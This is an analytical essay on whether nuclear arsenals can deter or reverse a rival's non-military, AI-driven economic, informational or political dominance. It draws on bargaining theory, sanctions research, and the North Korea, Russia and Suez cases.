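# Whether nuclear deterrence protects a state against non-military forms of AI dominance

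## What nuclear threats can deter, and what dominance without attack would mean

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the early Cold War, chiefly against rivals with large armies or arsenals of their own. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of whether deterrence also protects them from a rival that uses AI to become dominant without attacking.

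Suppose that the banks, power companies and ministries of a nuclear-armed state come to run on AI systems that firms in a rival country own and operate. The same systems answer most of its citizens' questions about politics. The rival's economy grows several times faster, and after fifteen years the government can refuse very few of the rival's demands. Neither state has attacked the other, and the government still has all its nuclear warheads. Could it have used them to prevent this, or could it use them now to undo it?

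A friendly state has already done something faintly similar to a nuclear-armed one. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nuclear-armed India was Anthropic's second-largest market, with 5.8% of the use of its chat service, and had just gained access to Mythos to strengthen its cyber defences, as Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* recounts. The harm was slight. The US government lifted the order on 1 July, and few institutions anywhere had come to depend on either model, since Fable 5 had been public for barely a week and only a few partners had Mythos 5, as the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*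 points out. India's nuclear weapons had no bearing on the episode, and it is hard to see how they could have.

### Deterrence, compellence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an act, whether or not it is an armed attack, by threatening harm that outweighs the gain from it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described it just as broadly in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, as dissuading an adversary from undesirable actions "up to and including a nuclear attack". In practice, a government can deter an act only if it can make a believable threat against it.

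Threats can also be used to make another state do something or stop something it is already doing, which the economist Thomas Schelling called compellence. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the state that yields has to change course in public. A state that yields to a deterrent threat does nothing, and can claim that it never meant to act. This difference matters for AI because economic growth, software sales and efforts to win an audience are all under way long before anyone regards them as a danger. "Stop selling to our banks" and "switch that service back on" are compellent demands, while "do not invade" is a deterrent one.

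Nuclear threats of either kind are most effective when the state making them has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing an attack. Governments obtain it by hiding and scattering their weapons. Britain keeps all of its weapons on submarines, Russia and China move some of theirs around on trucks, and the United States divides its forces among silos, submarines and bombers. Lalwani's co-author Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed even one submarine would have gained nothing worthwhile. The rest of this discussion assumes that the arsenal survives, because whether AI could find, disable or intercept nuclear forces is a different question.

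### What a deterrent threat needs

Noor (2023), in *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Doctrine*, writes that nuclear deterrence rests on communicating a threat and showing the capability and resolve to carry it out. Assuming a state has the capability, its threat must still meet four conditions to deter.

For a nuclear threat to deter an act, the threatening state must be able to recognise that act when it happens. An invasion has a date and a place, but a gain that a rival makes in many steps, each too small to be worth a war, may have neither. Strategists call this approach salami tactics.

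To deter an act by threatening punishment, a state must be able to identify who is responsible, because the punishment has to fall on somebody. A missile comes from a launch site, whereas a change in public opinion comes from millions of people, most of them the state's own citizens.

The rival must also know about a red line before it crosses it. Governments deliberately keep their red lines vague, and Pakistan has never published a nuclear doctrine, an ambiguity that Noor judges has served it well. But a rival can avoid crossing a vague line only if it knows roughly what kind of conduct the line covers.

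The threatening state must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A nuclear strike on a nuclear-armed rival invites destruction in return, so few will believe a government that threatens one over a modest injury. Noor makes the related point that a nuclear threat that is too extreme looks implausible and loses its effect. Willingness is a matter of degree, however, because a government can instead take steps that only raise the shared risk of all-out war (brinkmanship).

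Published policies give some idea of where governments think these conditions hold. Russia's is narrow. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) has a list of five conditions that allow nuclear use:

- the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies
- the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against them
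- interference with infrastructure that Russia's nuclear forces need in order to respond
- aggression with conventional weapons that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity
- a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across the border

Russia's nuclear doctrine does not list trade, finance or propaganda as grounds for nuclear use. Its wording on conventional attack did become looser in 2024. The 2020 version required such an attack to threaten "the very existence of the state" (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*). The 2024 version refers instead to a threat to sovereignty, which analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) call vague. A government that had surrendered its freedom of action to a foreign AI supplier might well say that it had lost its sovereignty, but this would not meet the Russian condition, because the threat must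 come from an attack with conventional weapons.

Pakistan's officials have described a much wider set of conditions for nuclear use. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002) report in *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* what General Khalid Kidwai, then head of the army's nuclear planning division, told them in Islamabad. He said Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if deterrence failed and India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled it economically, or pushed it into political destabilisation or large-scale internal subversion. More than two decades later, The Diplomat (2025) still listed economic strangulation, political destabilisation and internal subversion among Pakistan's red lines. So at least one nuclear-armed state claims to deter economic and political harm as well as invasion.

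The physicists' report gives a naval blockade and the stopping of the Indus's waters as examples of economic strangling. Unlike a blockade, stopping a river need not be an act of force. It is the closest thing in either country's policy to a foreign supplier shutting off a service that a population needs to live.

It is less clear that the wider threat is credible. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini asked Kidwai whether his conditions were too broad and vague, and he replied that rational leaders on both sides would stay well away from the threshold. His reply does little to answer the objection, because India can avoid "destabilisation" only if it can tell where destabilisation begins. All four conditions also assume that India will be identifiable as the cause of the harm. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini also noted that nobody discussed what Indian retaliation would do to Pakistan, although the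 prospect of that retaliation is what makes a nuclear strike over economic injury hard to believe.

### Economic, informational and political dominance

Non-military dominance is lasting power over another state's choices, gained through economic, informational or political means and without armed attack.

Economic dominance begins with market capture. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that capable AI agents effectively turn capital into labour, so countries with more advanced AI chips could outcompete the rest. Buyers elsewhere then depend on services that the seller's government can withdraw. The June suspension was one such withdrawal, and both the act and the department responsible were identifiable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent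 the letter.

India's dependence on foreign AI came from many voluntary purchases, most of them presumably sensible, and not from any single actor's decision. Business Standard's *Why China's AI model export rethink may force India to revisit AI* reports that Indian companies spent two years building products on American and Chinese models, picking whichever offered the best mix of capability, cost and performance. The dependence is also hard to end. The Atlantic Council notes that US export controls generally apply based on the company and the technology, wherever the servers are, and within weeks of the American order China was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its own best models.

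Informational dominance works by persuading a public or its leaders. For example, half the population might consult a rival country's AI assistant every day, and its answers might lean a little more each year towards a treaty that the rival wants. If voters came to favour the treaty, it would be hard to prove that the assistant had moved them, and harder still to show that it had deceived them rather than given them good arguments. The government would then sign the treaty with public support. How far AI can shift opinion is an empirical question, but even if the effect were strong, a nuclear planner would have no event to respond to.

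In the political form, a government loses control at home when officials and police stop obeying it, or when a faction friendlier to the rival replaces it. Kidwai's fourth condition describes a version of this caused by a foreign power. AI might help an outside power organise opponents or find officials who would change sides. Losing power is as grave an injury as a leadership can suffer, and a leadership facing removal has little left to lose, so it could be very willing to run nuclear risks. But it would be hard to establish that a foreign power was responsible, because domestic opponents have grievances of their own. A strike on a foreign capital would also not make the country's own police obey again.

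| | Recognisable act | Nameable author | Line known in advance | Willingness to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion (for comparison) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in outline | High if the state's survival is at stake |
| Economic | A withdrawal of service, yes; the growth of dependence, no | For a withdrawal, yes; otherwise many firms and customers | In Pakistan's policy, not in Russia's | Low, unless the country can no longer feed or power itself |
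| Informational | Rarely | Difficult to prove | In neither policy as such | Very low |
| Political | Collapse is plain, its foreign cause is not | Difficult, since local people do most of the work | In Pakistan's policy, not in Russia's | Possibly high, while the government still commands its forces |

A government can simply announce that it will treat the sudden loss of foreign AI services as an attack. Convincing others that it would accept its own destruction over such a loss is much harder, at least while substitutes exist. If hospitals and power grids could not run without the service, withdrawing it would resemble a blockade, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would be more credible. Even then, the threat would cover only withdrawal. It would not cover a rival that never withdrew the service but quietly obtained concessions because everyone knew it could.

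### Sabotage by cyberattack

Cyberattack is a borderline case of non-military dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages that a breakthrough in AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, whereas a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance altogether. Their examples of subnuclear dominance are weapons rather than the non-military means considered here, and include advanced drones and a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure without warning. Using such a weapon would be an attack, which the victim could answer by nuclear or other means.

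The author of a cyberattack may be hard to identify. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of ways states might sabotage one another's AI projects, rising from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to strikes on data centres. They note that some of the covert methods leave few signs of intrusion. That makes these methods harder to deter. Still, a victim that traces the damage has found a hostile act, and Russia's policy already covers interference that would disrupt its nuclear response. Deterrence is more difficult when a blackout follows from a foreign supplier ending a contract. The blackout could hurt just as many people, but the supplier hasn't broken into anything and has only stopped providing what it owns.

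### Three degrees of loss

Arguments about AI and national power often fail to distinguish between three outcomes that differ greatly in seriousness. A state may become poorer relative to a rival. It may have to make concessions on particular policies, such as a tariff, a technical standard or its support for an ally. Or its government may lose control of the country, so that outsiders or their clients decide who rules.

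The most extreme form of dominance is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called in 2014 a "decisive strategic advantage", a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country might reach it without aggression and without breaking any international norm. The route starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. If machines took over physical labour too, the leading country's growth might keep accelerating until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. The essay is openly speculative, and it sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

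However, a share of output measures relative wealth, and a state can lose nearly all of its share while growing richer. If two economies start at the same size and one doubles every year while the other doubles every ten years, the slower one will be twice as rich after a decade, but its share of their combined output will have fallen from half to about 0.2%. Researchers at RAND call a gap that keeps widening on its own a decisive economic advantage. Even with that advantage, the richer state would still need some further step to control the poorer state's decisions.

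Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons set an upper bound on coercion, because threatening a nuclear-armed state's territory or the survival of its regime risks escalation. He also complained that the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" combines several different things. His bound protects a government's hold on power, and perhaps the few policies for which it would risk war. It doesn't protect a state's share of world output or prevent a long series of smaller concessions, which is why North Korea can be desperately poor beside its adversaries while its government stays in power. The two positions conflict only if great relative poverty, or enough small concessions, can bring down the government without any single act that a nuclear threat could have deterred.

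## The view that an arsenal limits what a richer rival can impose

In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, reprinted from the journal Foreign Affairs, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) expect AI to make some states much richer and stronger than others. They argue that the leading state still could not dictate to a poorer nuclear-armed state, at least on the matters the poorer state cares about most. They note that the US economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either government to do what it wants. They attribute this largely to the two countries' arsenals.

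Most of the article is about whether AI could disarm nuclear forces, and economic pressure gets only a few lines. In an interview published in March 2026, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked Winter-Levy whether a state with superintelligent AI could coerce other nuclear powers through economic, informational or cyber channels, without needing its nuclear weapons. He agreed that new technologies might "route around nuclear weapons", but doubted that they would take a rival very far as long as the target could still devastate the rival's cities. He said that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea but little ability to move it on issues it cares about. He called the record of sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

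He bases his answer on a theory of bargaining and on history rather than on an estimate of what AI could do. If the theory is right, it should apply however large the economic gap becomes. But if North Korea has held out for reasons unrelated to its weapons, its example is little guide to what would happen to countries that trade heavily with the AI leader.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, reaches a similar conclusion in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He compares a great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's.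 Before 1945, a state so outmatched would have needed a great-power ally to survive, but Fearon argues that North Korea no longer does. By the same reasoning, massive growth from AGI would give another country no meaningful military advantage over North Korea.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a more limited claim in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. They expect that if the United States lost the AI race with its arsenal intact, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe. They note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable.

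Winter-Levy describes a much broader protection than the defense of territory, one that also covers a regime's survival and applies to economic pressure as well as invasion. Fearon's position is between these two. His main conclusion is about what a rival could achieve through military action, but he adds that a state can respond to any kind of coercive threat by creating nuclear risk if the matter is important enough to it. His one exception is an AGI that could quickly persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted, which would be "a God-like power against which nothing much could be done". Fearon considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead.

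### Resolve, risk and wealth

Winter-Levy credits this Cold War theory to Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis. Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Wealth used to protect a country by paying for the army that an enemy had to defeat first. Once both sides can destroy each other's cities regardless of who is winning on the battlefield, a richer state's extra tanks and warheads matter much less. Jervis concluded that crises between such states depend mainly on which side cares more about the outcome.

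A government shows how much it cares through brinkmanship, which Schelling analysed. It can put its forces on alert or move missiles, and each step adds some chance that an accident or a misjudgement will start a war neither side wants. A government can credibly threaten to run a 5% risk of catastrophe even when no one would believe a threat to cause one on purpose.

Some simple arithmetic shows how such a contest ends. Suppose that a rival makes a demand of a nuclear-armed state. Conceding would cost the defender v and a nuclear war would cost it D. The crisis has reached a point where standing firm carries a probability p of war, and if war does not come, the rival gives up. Standing firm then has an expected cost of pD, so the defender does better to stand firm as long as

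p < v/D

The challenger gains g if the defender concedes and loses D in a war. Pressing on is worth (1 − p)g − pD to it, which is positive as long as

p < g/(g + D)

Let v be 50, g be 5 and D be 100, so the issue matters ten times as much to the defender. The defender will tolerate a risk of up to 50% and the challenger a risk of just under 5%. If the risk climbs gradually, the challenger withdraws long before the defender would give in.

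Neither formula includes the size of either economy, so the rival's wealth matters only if it changes v, g or D, as these variations on the example show.

| Change to the example | Defender's limit | Challenger's limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (v = 50, g = 5, D = 100) | 50% | 4.8% |
| The rival's economy grows tenfold, with v, g and D unchanged | 50% | 4.8% |
| The rival has more to lose, so war would cost it 200 | 50% | 2.4% |
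| Winning becomes worth 50 to the rival | 50% | 33% |
| Refusal costs the defender 20 in lost trade or services | 30% | 4.8% |
| The demand costs the defender only 4 | 4% | 4.8% |

Growth can make a rival more cautious, since a richer country has more to lose in a war. But growth helps the rival if it lets the rival do more harm to a defender that refuses its demands. Suppose a defender that stands firm loses 20 for certain, through sanctions or the loss of AI services, in addition to pD. This has the same effect as reducing v from 50 to 30, so the defender's limit falls to (50 − 20)/100, or 30%, which is still well above the rival's own limit. If the certain loss rose above about 45, the defender would give way first, and above 50 it would give way even with no danger of war. A rival could get the same result by paying the defender to concede instead of punishing refusal.

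The theory does not rule out economic coercion of a nuclear-armed state, but it implies that the pressure works only if it is nearly as bad as the concession. That is very hard to achieve when the demand would end the regime. When a demand is worth less than about 4.8 to the defender, the rival is already more willing to run risks than the defender is, which makes it attractive to split a large demand into small steps.

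The arithmetic also assumes that the defender knows v. A government can picture a nuclear war fairly well, but Winter-Levy himself remarked that there is far more uncertainty about life after another state has won the AI race, including whether it would be "that bad an outcome". He was explaining why a leader would hesitate to launch a first strike, but the same uncertainty would weaken the resolve of a leader who was losing ground slowly and had to decide whether preventing the loss was worth even a small risk of annihilation.

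### The record of nuclear threats

A demand that a rival lift sanctions or restore a service is compellence, and nuclear weapons seem poorly suited to it. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that a compellent threat works best when the state making it could seize the thing in dispute, or could carry out the threat without serious consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, because they cannot seize a frozen bank account and using them would have terrible consequences for the user.

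The two political scientists tested this on more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001, and developed the work in their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear-armed states succeeded in only 10 of their attempts (20%), while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 32% of theirs. A threat counted even if the nuclear state did not mention its weapons. The book also did not find that nuclear states manipulate risk as strategists of the 1960s expected, which counts against the bidding model as a description of what governments do.

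Other researchers read the same threats differently. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* reports that non-nuclear challengers have succeeded in 16 of 69 attempts since 1945, or 23%. That is close to the nuclear states' 20%, so the apparent handicap of nuclear weapons largely disappears when the comparison excludes the years before they existed. The article also concludes that the balance of nuclear forces affects who succeeds. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find a 30% success rate for nuclear compellence and expect it to work best for a state that can inflict much more nuclear damage than its opponent. Sechser and Fuhrmann count 10 successes in 19 cases of explicit nuclear threats, according to a review quoted by the Center for Security Policy Studies (2017). This is the most favourable figure, but the sample is small and governments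 choose when to make such threats.

None of these findings gives a poorer state much reason to expect that nuclear threats would reverse economic harm. If nuclear superiority helps, a rich rival is more likely to have it. If superiority does not help, the poorer state's threats would still fail more often than they work.

According to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann also found that nuclear-armed states are just as likely as others to make concessions in high-stakes confrontations. If an arsenal helped a government resist pressure, nuclear-armed states should concede less often. Winter-Levy could answer that the comparison is uneven, since a challenger that confronts a nuclear power is likely to be unusually determined or to have kept its demands modest. That answer is reasonable, but this evidence still doesn't support the claim that an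 arsenal helps a state resist pressure.

A government could try to make an economic red line more believable by automating its response. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) considers a similar idea for military threats, in which Russia invades Estonia and leaves a computer to retaliate if NATO intervenes. Automation might lend some credibility to a threat that would ordinarily lack it. But if the economic injury were gradual dependence, an automated system would still have no event to respond to.

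### North Korea

The United States has restricted trade with North Korea since 1950. Wider sanctions began after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006, when the UN Security Council demanded that it stop testing and abandon its nuclear weapons completely, verifiably and irreversibly. The early measures mostly covered arms and luxury goods. In 2016 and 2017 the Council banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and told other countries to send North Korean workers home.

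The damage was severe. South Korea's trade promotion agency estimated that North Korean exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $0.24 billion in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018.

North Korea made some concessions, though never on the main demand. In 2007 it shut down its reactor at Yongbyon after recovering about $25 million that a bank in Macau had frozen under American pressure, and in 2008 it blew up the cooling tower. In 2018 Kim Jong Un suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests and demolished tunnels at the test site. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief from the heaviest sanctions, but President Trump turned him down. Kim resumed long-range missile tests in 2022, and the same year his parliament passed a law declaring the country's nuclear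 status irreversible.

Winter-Levy is right that an enormous economic advantage failed to move North Korea on the issue it cares about most. But the demand was for the arsenal itself, which Kim probably regards as what keeps him alive, so v in the model was close to its maximum. It is hard to infer from this how North Korea would respond to a demand for something it values less, and the frozen $25 million suggests that modest pressure could sometimes win small concessions.

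The refusal also has good explanations that do not involve nuclear weapons. China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and has never wanted the state to collapse. Russia became a second patron, and in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The economy was already so closed that foreigners had little left to withhold, and the people who went hungry could not remove their leaders. The government had also defied Washington for half a century before its first nuclear test. Nuclear weapons only partly explain even the absence of an American invasion, because, as Fearon notes, Seoul is close enough for a conventional missile barrage to do terrible damage.

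### Russia since 2022

Russia is a more direct test because its president explicitly linked his nuclear forces to sanctions. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies announced that they would cut several Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves. The next day, Vladimir Putin ordered his defence minister and chief of the general staff to put the country's nuclear deterrent forces on a special regime of combat duty. He said on television that he was responding to illegal sanctions and to aggressive statements by senior officials of NATO countries.

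Whatever Putin meant by his order, it did not prevent or undo the sanctions. Western governments immobilised about $300 billion of the reserves of Russia's central bank, and over the following months they restricted exports of chips and machinery to Russia and banned most imports of Russian oil.

Western governments were much more careful about force. They refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and President Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. Yet in the same few weeks, facing the same arsenal, they imposed the heaviest sanctions they had ever placed on a large economy. They limited those sanctions mostly for economic reasons. In December 2022, for example, the G7 countries capped the price of Russian oil at $60 a barrel because they wanted to cut Russia's income without taking its oil off the world market.

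The main demand was that Russia end the invasion and withdraw, which it had not done by the end of 2025. Russian troops did leave the outskirts of Kyiv, the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson in 2022, but they left because of Ukrainian resistance.

The sanctions hurt Russia's economy, but the losses were bearable. According to official figures, the economy shrank by 1% to 2% in 2022 and then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, helped by war spending and by oil sales to China and India. Inflation pushed the central bank to raise its interest rate to 21% in October 2024. Losses of this size might explain why Putin did not go further than his order, which added very little to the risk of war. American officials reported no significant change in the readiness of Russia's forces. A leader who can live with the sanctions has no reason to run a 5% risk of destruction to remove them.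 It is unknown how Russia would have responded to sanctions it could not live with.

### How often sanctions succeed against anybody

Sanctions usually fail, so two failures against nuclear-armed states are limited evidence that an arsenal helps a state resist them. The standard count, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007) by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, covers 204 episodes and classes 34% as successes. The researchers gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target met the demand and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the product was 9 or more. The success rate was 51% for modest changes of policy, 31% for efforts to weaken a country's military and 21% for efforts to stop a military campaign.

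The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed among 115 cases and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, military force had produced the result or the target had never really conceded. But both counts may understate the power of economic pressure, because some governments give in to a private warning before sanctions begin.

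The two cases are only weak evidence for Winter-Levy's position, because sanctions would probably have failed in both even if arsenals made no difference. On the more generous count, sanctions to weaken a military fail 69% of the time and sanctions to stop a campaign fail 79% of the time, so the chance of both failing would be about 55% (0.69 × 0.79). An arsenal that made failure certain would raise that chance to 100%, which is less than double.

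Governments without nuclear weapons have also held out for a long time. Cuba's communist leaders refused to give up power through six decades of American embargo. Saddam Hussein gave up his unconventional weapons programmes during more than twelve years of crippling UN sanctions but kept control of Iraq until an American-led invasion removed him in about three weeks. Iraq suggests where an arsenal makes a difference, because Saddam could withstand economic pressure without one but could not deter the invasion.

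A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva lists failed American threats, including those against Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990–91 and 2003, Serbia in 1999 and Afghanistan in 2001. The United States then used force in all five of these cases, but doing so against North Korea would be extremely dangerous. An arsenal seems to protect a government less from initial pressure than from what a stronger state might do when that pressure fails.

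A nuclear-armed state has also given way quickly to economic pressure from an ally. Britain, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, invaded Egypt with France and Israel in the autumn of 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States, which opposed the invasion, refused to support the falling pound and blocked British access to money from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain accepted a ceasefire within days of its troops landing and had left by the end of the year. Its bomb was irrelevant because no British government would have threatened Washington over the canal.

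Dependence on a foreign AI supplier resembles Britain's position during the Suez crisis more closely than North Korea's. Britain had an open economy and relied on American finance, so the United States could hurt it simply by declining to help. North Korea is hard to hurt partly because it is so isolated. A rival cannot disrupt a country's hospitals by withdrawing AI they never relied on, but few nuclear-armed states would accept North Korea's poverty to gain that protection.

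### Survival as the protection claimed

Winter-Levy could accept nearly all of this, since he claimed only that an arsenal limits how far a state can be coerced, not that it ends pressure or competition between states. Britain's government did not think its survival was at stake over Suez. Kim and Putin resisted on matters they considered vital, and both were still in power at the end of 2025, although sanctions had made their countries poorer than they would otherwise have been.

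This is a fair statement of the position, and it narrows the disagreement considerably. But if a matter counts as vital whenever a nuclear-armed state refuses to concede it, the claim can never be wrong. Testing it requires a list of vital interests drawn up in advance, such as the one in the 80,000 Hours interview, "territorial integrity or regime survival".

Even territory is less secure than that list implies. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held some of it into the following spring. Russia drove the Ukrainians out by conventional means. The limit presumably applies to losses large enough to threaten the state, and a leader must judge which losses are that large.

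The record better supports the claim that an arsenal helps a regime survive, at least against invasion. No foreign army has overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. An arsenal's value against threats from a government's own economy or people is less clear, and the Soviet Union collapsed with thousands of warheads intact. North Korea and Russia both have strong police forces, weak oppositions and customers or patrons abroad. Governments like that often last without nuclear weapons.

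Winter-Levy also makes an argument that does not depend on arsenals. The United States had unquestioned technological superiority over its opponents in Vietnam and over the Taliban in Afghanistan, but lost both wars after trying for years to impose its political preferences. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that no capability guarantees that one state can make another do what it wants.

These examples fit the idea that resolve matters more than wealth. North Vietnam and the Taliban were fighting for control of their own countries, while the United States could withdraw. North Vietnam also had help from China and the Soviet Union, and the Taliban had sanctuaries in Pakistan. But neither had nuclear weapons, so their success is evidence that a determined population can resist a richer power, not that an arsenal makes resistance possible.

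They were also wars of occupation. American soldiers were visibly foreign, and their presence gave people a reason to join the other side. An AI supplier would not station troops, and its customers would have chosen to buy from it. The willingness to suffer that defeated the United States in Vietnam might never develop against a company whose product most people found useful.

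## The view that dominance without attack leaves nothing to retaliate against

The view opposed to Winter-Levy's is that a rival with much better AI might not need to impose anything on a nuclear-armed state. The rival could grow rich through trade, ask the state for concessions too small to fight over, or convince its government that resistance is a mistake. Any one of these arguments could be wrong even if the others are right.

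### Growth without a hostile act

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay describes how one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Along the way, the leader mostly sells things to other countries, and its actions toward them are what matter most for deterrence.

Davidson gives the example of German factories in a world where the United States builds AGI first. The United States would then have abundant cognitive labour, which is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI systems would therefore show German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. If several American AI companies competed for this business, the German firms might keep most of the gains. A single American company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains itself, but the German firms would presumably still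 benefit, because otherwise they would refuse the deal.

Germany has no nuclear weapons, but manufacturers in France and India, which do, would find the purchase just as attractive. Their governments would have no reason to threaten the seller at the time of purchase. In the bargaining model above, v is the loss a state suffers by going along with its rival. For a profitable purchase v is negative, so avoiding it isn't worth any risk of war. Any harm comes later and from many purchases together, as the buyer's relative position weakens and its alternatives disappear.

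By then the government could only demand that its rival slow down. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explains why such demands are awkward. A state that makes a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely for the other side to cross a line. A compellent threat needs a deadline and a statement of how much compliance is enough, because a rival told to "go back" has to know how far. A government that wanted to limit a rival's growth would therefore have to name a share of world output and a date. It would also have to convince the rival that it would ask for nothing more afterwards, since a country told to hold its share at 40% could reasonably expect to be told 35% the following year.

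Such a demand also reverses the two states' positions, because the rival is now defending something it already has. If each side has 50 at stake and would lose 100 in a war, the brinkmanship formulas imply that the state making the demand gives up once the risk of war passes 33%, while the rival holds out until 50%.

This argument goes further than Davidson does. His essay supports the claim that dominance could come without aggression, but because he sets aside armed intervention by other countries, it does not support the claim that nuclear threats could do nothing about it. He also doubts that trade alone would produce dominance. Selling a technology helps other countries copy it, and he expects that, by default, most manufacturing after AGI would happen outside the United States. He thinks a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to keep its technology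 from spreading, which would mean blocking sales that its own companies wanted to make.

So peaceful trade that benefits everyone is the kind least likely to make one country dominant. A country is more likely to become dominant if its government deliberately withholds technology, which is a policy with a specific date and a responsible ministry.

A refusal to sell is a weak basis for a nuclear threat. Schelling compares this kind of pressure to a landlord who turns off a tenant's water and electricity instead of throwing him out. He also describes how, in June 1945, French troops who had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Rather than try, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew, and Schelling reports that this worked.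 The case shows how a rival can get around a promise to fight by doing something the promise doesn't cover. It doesn't show how a nuclear-armed state would react, because France was an ally without nuclear weapons and its army could not function without those supplies. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China has responded with export controls on minerals rather than nuclear threats.

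Davidson also considers a country that takes resources nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent without touching anyone's territory. This would be easier to recognise as a hostile act than economic growth, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation of outer space and other governments could watch the launches. Davidson notes that they might refuse to let one country take everything if they expected it to dominate them afterwards.

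### Concessions taken one at a time

*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to slice off pieces of their own party like salami. Schelling illustrates the tactic with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

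Maass lists several conditions that make the tactic attractive, including the prospect of damaging retaliation, gains that the victim is unlikely to reverse, and a way to calm the victim's fear of further demands. Dependence on AI could meet all three. Nuclear retaliation is the most damaging kind, a ministry that has rebuilt its work around a foreign system will struggle to go back, and each new contract can look like ordinary business.

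*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, applies the tactic to a state with a large technological and industrial lead, which could build up leverage and then demand individual concessions. In its example, the United States wants China to accept Taiwan's independence, so it gradually builds conventional forces that China cannot match and uses propaganda to persuade the Chinese elite that they could not win a war over Taiwan. The essay also suggests deniable automated attacks on a rival's industry and military research. Only part of this strategy bears on dominance without attack, because a military build-up and sabotage are military means, but a state could use commercial leverage in the same way.

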